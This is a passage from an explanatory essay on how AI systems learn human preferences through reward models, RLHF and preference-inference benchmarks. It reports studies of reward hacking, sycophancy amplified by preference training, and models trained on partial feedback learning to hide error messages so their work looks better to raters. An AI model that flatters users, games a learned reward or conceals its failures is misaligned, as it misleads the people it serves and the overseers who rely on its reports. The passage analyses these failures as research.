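Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. It predicts that a rater will choose A with probability σ(1), or 73%. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater chooses A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater chooses B. When 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the total loss is smallest if the two rewards differ by log(73/27), which is about 1.

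This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and β = 1, so the reward model treats the 27 people who chose B as having made random errors. They may instead have different tastes, or the majority may be making a systematic mistake. For example, if 60 out of 100 raters choose B because it is longer, although A is correct, the loss is smallest when B's reward is 0.41 higher than A's. Asking more raters of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

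Finally, developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Another common method, *direct preference optimisation*, uses the same formula but trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

### Why the worst cases need not arise

Every reward function fits a person's behaviour if the planner could be anything, but the Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models allows only one planner. Similarly, the counting arguments about desserts and holidays apply to a learner that must allow for any pattern of preferences. A reward model built on a pretrained network can instead apply what it learns from one polite, accurate answer to millions of others, because the network already represents them as similar.

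Learning from text still requires assumptions, because speech is behaviour too. When Ana says "I wish I hadn't eaten the cake", that is an action, just as eating it was. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), each request a customer makes when booking a flight changes the probabilities of different reward functions over price, airline and other features. The calculation requires a model of how people with given preferences talk, just as inference from actions requires a planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended noisy rationality to cover what people say as well as what they choose.

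Ana may say she regrets the cake because she does, or because people expect her to. Taking her words as a sign of regret is a normative assumption, as it was with her sigh. More text can't confirm it, because interpreting that text requires the same kind of assumption.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that what people say about their preferences carries information. It used data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities, such as factual accuracy, mattered to them in an AI's answers, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who put more weight on a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on the paper's text measures of that quality. Specific remarks were a better guide to specific features. For example, people who asked for shorter answers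 gave length less weight in their ratings. A system that reads "I value accuracy" therefore still has to work out what makes an answer seem accurate to that person.

### How well do models infer one person's preferences?

Preference inference is easiest to test on simulated people, because their true preferences are known. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated traveller. After each of five rounds, the model was told which flight the traveller had chosen. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the traveller had one of 624 possible sets of preferences. An ideal reasoner kept a probability for each set and updated it with Bayes' rule.

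| Recommender | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no special training | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, the best untrained model | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on travellers' true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal reasoner | 58% | 81% |

Google Research's summary *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes training language models to infer people's flight preferences, a task where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Models not trained for this task often fell back on rules such as "everyone wants the cheapest flight". Training on the guesses of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, including its mistakes, worked better than training on the right answers, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping.

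The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the low scores are probably out of date. The finding that a model can learn to update its guesses about someone is more lasting. But these travellers always chose according to their reward functions, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can tell wants from mistakes. The ideal reasoner also had the complete list of 624 reward functions.

A model can also learn preferences by asking questions. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users up to three hidden preferences, which the users revealed only when a question touched on them. Across all tasks, including a game of Twenty Questions, success rates ranged from 32% to 98% and generally fell as the number of hidden preferences rose. In one example, a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about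 dietary restrictions in its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, first asked about regions, regional dishes and festivals, and asked about diet in its fifth. A model with a good idea of what people tend to care about can use that structure to search a large space of preferences with fewer questions.

Preferences that change with the situation are harder to learn. *CUPID* (2025) tested whether models could work out from earlier conversations which preference applied to a new request. No model scored above 60% on a measure that rewards finding the right preferences and penalises adding wrong ones, and most scored below 50%. Even when the researchers showed them only the relevant conversations, less than 70% of what the models inferred was correct.

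#### Real people

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted the preferences of a group much better than those of its individual members. The study brought back 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, and ranked them. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the person's profile and the four conversations and asked it to predict the ranking. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so GPT-4o fell well short of what was possible. But when the researchers combined the rankings across everyone, its estimates of each model's popularity had a correlation of 0.99 with the real ones.

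In Chen and colleagues' data, using personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of shared tastes improved them by 1.11. One reason is a shortage of data about each person, since the median person had six conversations.

Personal tastes may still matter a great deal. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a model of choice to about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers. Under this model, people would prefer an answer chosen from ten language models' answers to the single best model's answer 54% of the time if the selection used only the prompt, and 65% if it also used the person's tastes. In a simulation, 40 of a person's choices were enough to close 58% of the gap in benefit between the two methods. These predictions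 come from a choice model that itself assumes noisy rationality, but they suggest that learning something useful about one person's tastes takes dozens of choices rather than thousands.

### How do reward models cope with new cases?

A reward model should recognise that the best answer depends on who is asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 cases. Each case has four answers in different styles and four versions of the prompt, one suited to each answer. In one case, a short, formal answer suited a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a long, casual one suited a request to explain it at a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

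Here the prompt makes the preference clear, so ambiguity about what the person wants can't explain the failures. A more likely cause is that reward models learn what raters like on average and don't adjust enough to the request. But language models wrote the prompts and answers, so reward models may do better or worse on real requests.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which uses new prompts written by people, than on the original RewardBench. Its designers also intended it to be harder, so the unfamiliar prompts explain only part of the drop. Reward models that did well on it also tended to be more useful for choosing answers and training models. Some designs handle new cases better than others. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a reward model that looks up evidence before judging long answers. It was trained on only 27,000 examples but clearly beat comparable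 models on subjects outside its training data.

### Optimising a learned reward

A reward model can be right about nearly every answer raters have seen and still badly mislead a system. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a language model produces one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The learned reward gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

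Suppose only the third answer has the confident tone, so the feature is 0, 0 and 1. The learned rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. If raters compare different answers drawn from the model, the reward model ranks about 92% of the pairs correctly, because the third answer hardly ever comes up. Training then changes the probability of each answer z from π₀(z) to

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) exp(r(z)/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour. A smaller λ means harder optimisation.

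| Penalty λ | Share of the third answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Gentle optimisation helps because it moves the model from the second answer to the first. Hard optimisation moves it to the worst answer, even though the learned reward rises throughout.

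*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret once a system optimises the learned reward. In the example, if the third answer were a hundred times rarer, the reward model would rank more than 99.9% of pairs correctly, but with λ = 0.01 the system would still give that answer 90% of the time. Good coverage would prevent this. If every answer made up at least 10% of the data and the average error were 0.01, the error on any one answer could be at most 0.1. But the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so the main cause of this problem is that almost every long answer is missing from the data.

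Large models show the same curve. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the learned reward kept rising during training, while the score from a stronger "gold" reward model rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Because the gold model stood in for people, the experiment directly shows only differences between two reward models and is indirect evidence of how people would have judged the answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the pattern across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

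Collecting more comparisons of a system's early answers may not be enough to keep its reward model accurate. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that cannot represent raters' preferences exactly learns the best approximation for the answers the system gave at the start. As training changes those answers, the approximation gets worse, even with unlimited comparisons of the early ones.

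### Flattery

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, and a common explanation is that raters reward flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation makes a model more flattering if flattering answers are over-represented among the high-reward answers it could already give. Whether raters cause this depends on how much they like being agreed with.

Human raters seem to like agreement less than people often suppose. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much the answers in three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was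 appropriate. When users made invalid moral or personal claims, raters on Arena still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the third collection, recruited across five countries to represent diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This supports Sahoo and colleagues' concern about who does the rating.

A reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user even when raters reward only true answers. If users are right in most of the comparisons, "agree with the user" and "say what is true" both fit nearly all of the raters' choices. This is the same ambiguity as in Ana's desserts, and more comparisons of this kind would not resolve it. Comparisons in which the user is wrong would help, provided the raters know it.

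Removing flattering examples from preference data may not stop a model from learning to flatter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn flattery from preference data that contains no overt flattery. In that data, the preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.93% versus 6.41%). The signal appears to be spread thinly over many examples, which makes it hard to find and remove.

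In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on preferences raised flattery by 0.50 on a ten-point scale. Each extra point of flattery was associated with a user rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for length. Specificity was associated with a larger increase of 4.88 points. If people reward flattery against their own interests, the training error comes from a wrong model of the rater, because the Bradley-Terry formula treats anything that reliably wins comparisons as something people want.

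### What raters cannot see

Suppose an assistant installs software successfully 80% of the time. Raters give 1 if they see no error message and 0 if they see one. An assistant that shows its full log earns 0.8 on average, while one that hides error messages earns 1, though its installations succeed no more often.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that training a model on feedback from raters who see only part of what happened can lead it to make its work look better than it is, or to waste effort showing raters how well it did. Both problems arise because the training wrongly assumes that raters see everything that happened.

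Modelling what raters believe about the hidden part can improve the result, and small experiments in the same paper support this. But developers then have to know those beliefs. Someone who gives a high rating to an answer with no visible errors may not care about errors, or may assume there are none. Similarly, Ben's observer couldn't tell whether he disliked the café or thought it was shut.

### Has practice escaped the limits?

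The theorems describe idealised learners, and real ones arguably do much better. Human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on feedback, to those of a model with 175 billion weights without comparable training. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on preferences collected two years earlier still produced models that people liked better, even in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the data did not cover. A learner that had to allow for arbitrary preferences could not have learned this from a few thousand conversations. Over-optimisation also comes after a period of real improvement, so developers can often stop in time.

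This is strong evidence that the combinatorial explosion need not prevent AI systems from learning human preferences. Those preferences have enough structure, and pretraining captures enough of it, that a system can learn much about them from a manageable number of comparisons.

The same evidence does much less to show whether these systems have learned what people want or only what they approve of. Nearly every success with real people consists of winning their votes or predicting their choices, and a system that had learned only to win approval would score just as well. Some results suggest that what people approve of can differ from what benefits them. In Kirk and colleagues' data, each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 57% higher odds that the person would choose it. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' film experiment, participants in one group could confirm or remove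 the system's guesses about their tastes. They preferred the resulting description of themselves, but it predicted their choices no better.

The systems may still have the right concept. A language model may be able to explain perfectly well why a flattering answer is bad for someone, and Barnett and Yudkowsky's argument was partly about this ability. But the comparisons reward an answer for being chosen, regardless of what the model could say about it.

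Better tests would compare people's immediate ratings with what they say later, or once they know whether the answer was true. That would expose many cases in which immediate approval is a poor guide to what people want. But Ana may still defend the cake in the evening and regret it at breakfast. An assistant could learn to predict her ratings perfectly at either time, so the developer's choice of when to ask would determine which rating counts as her preference.
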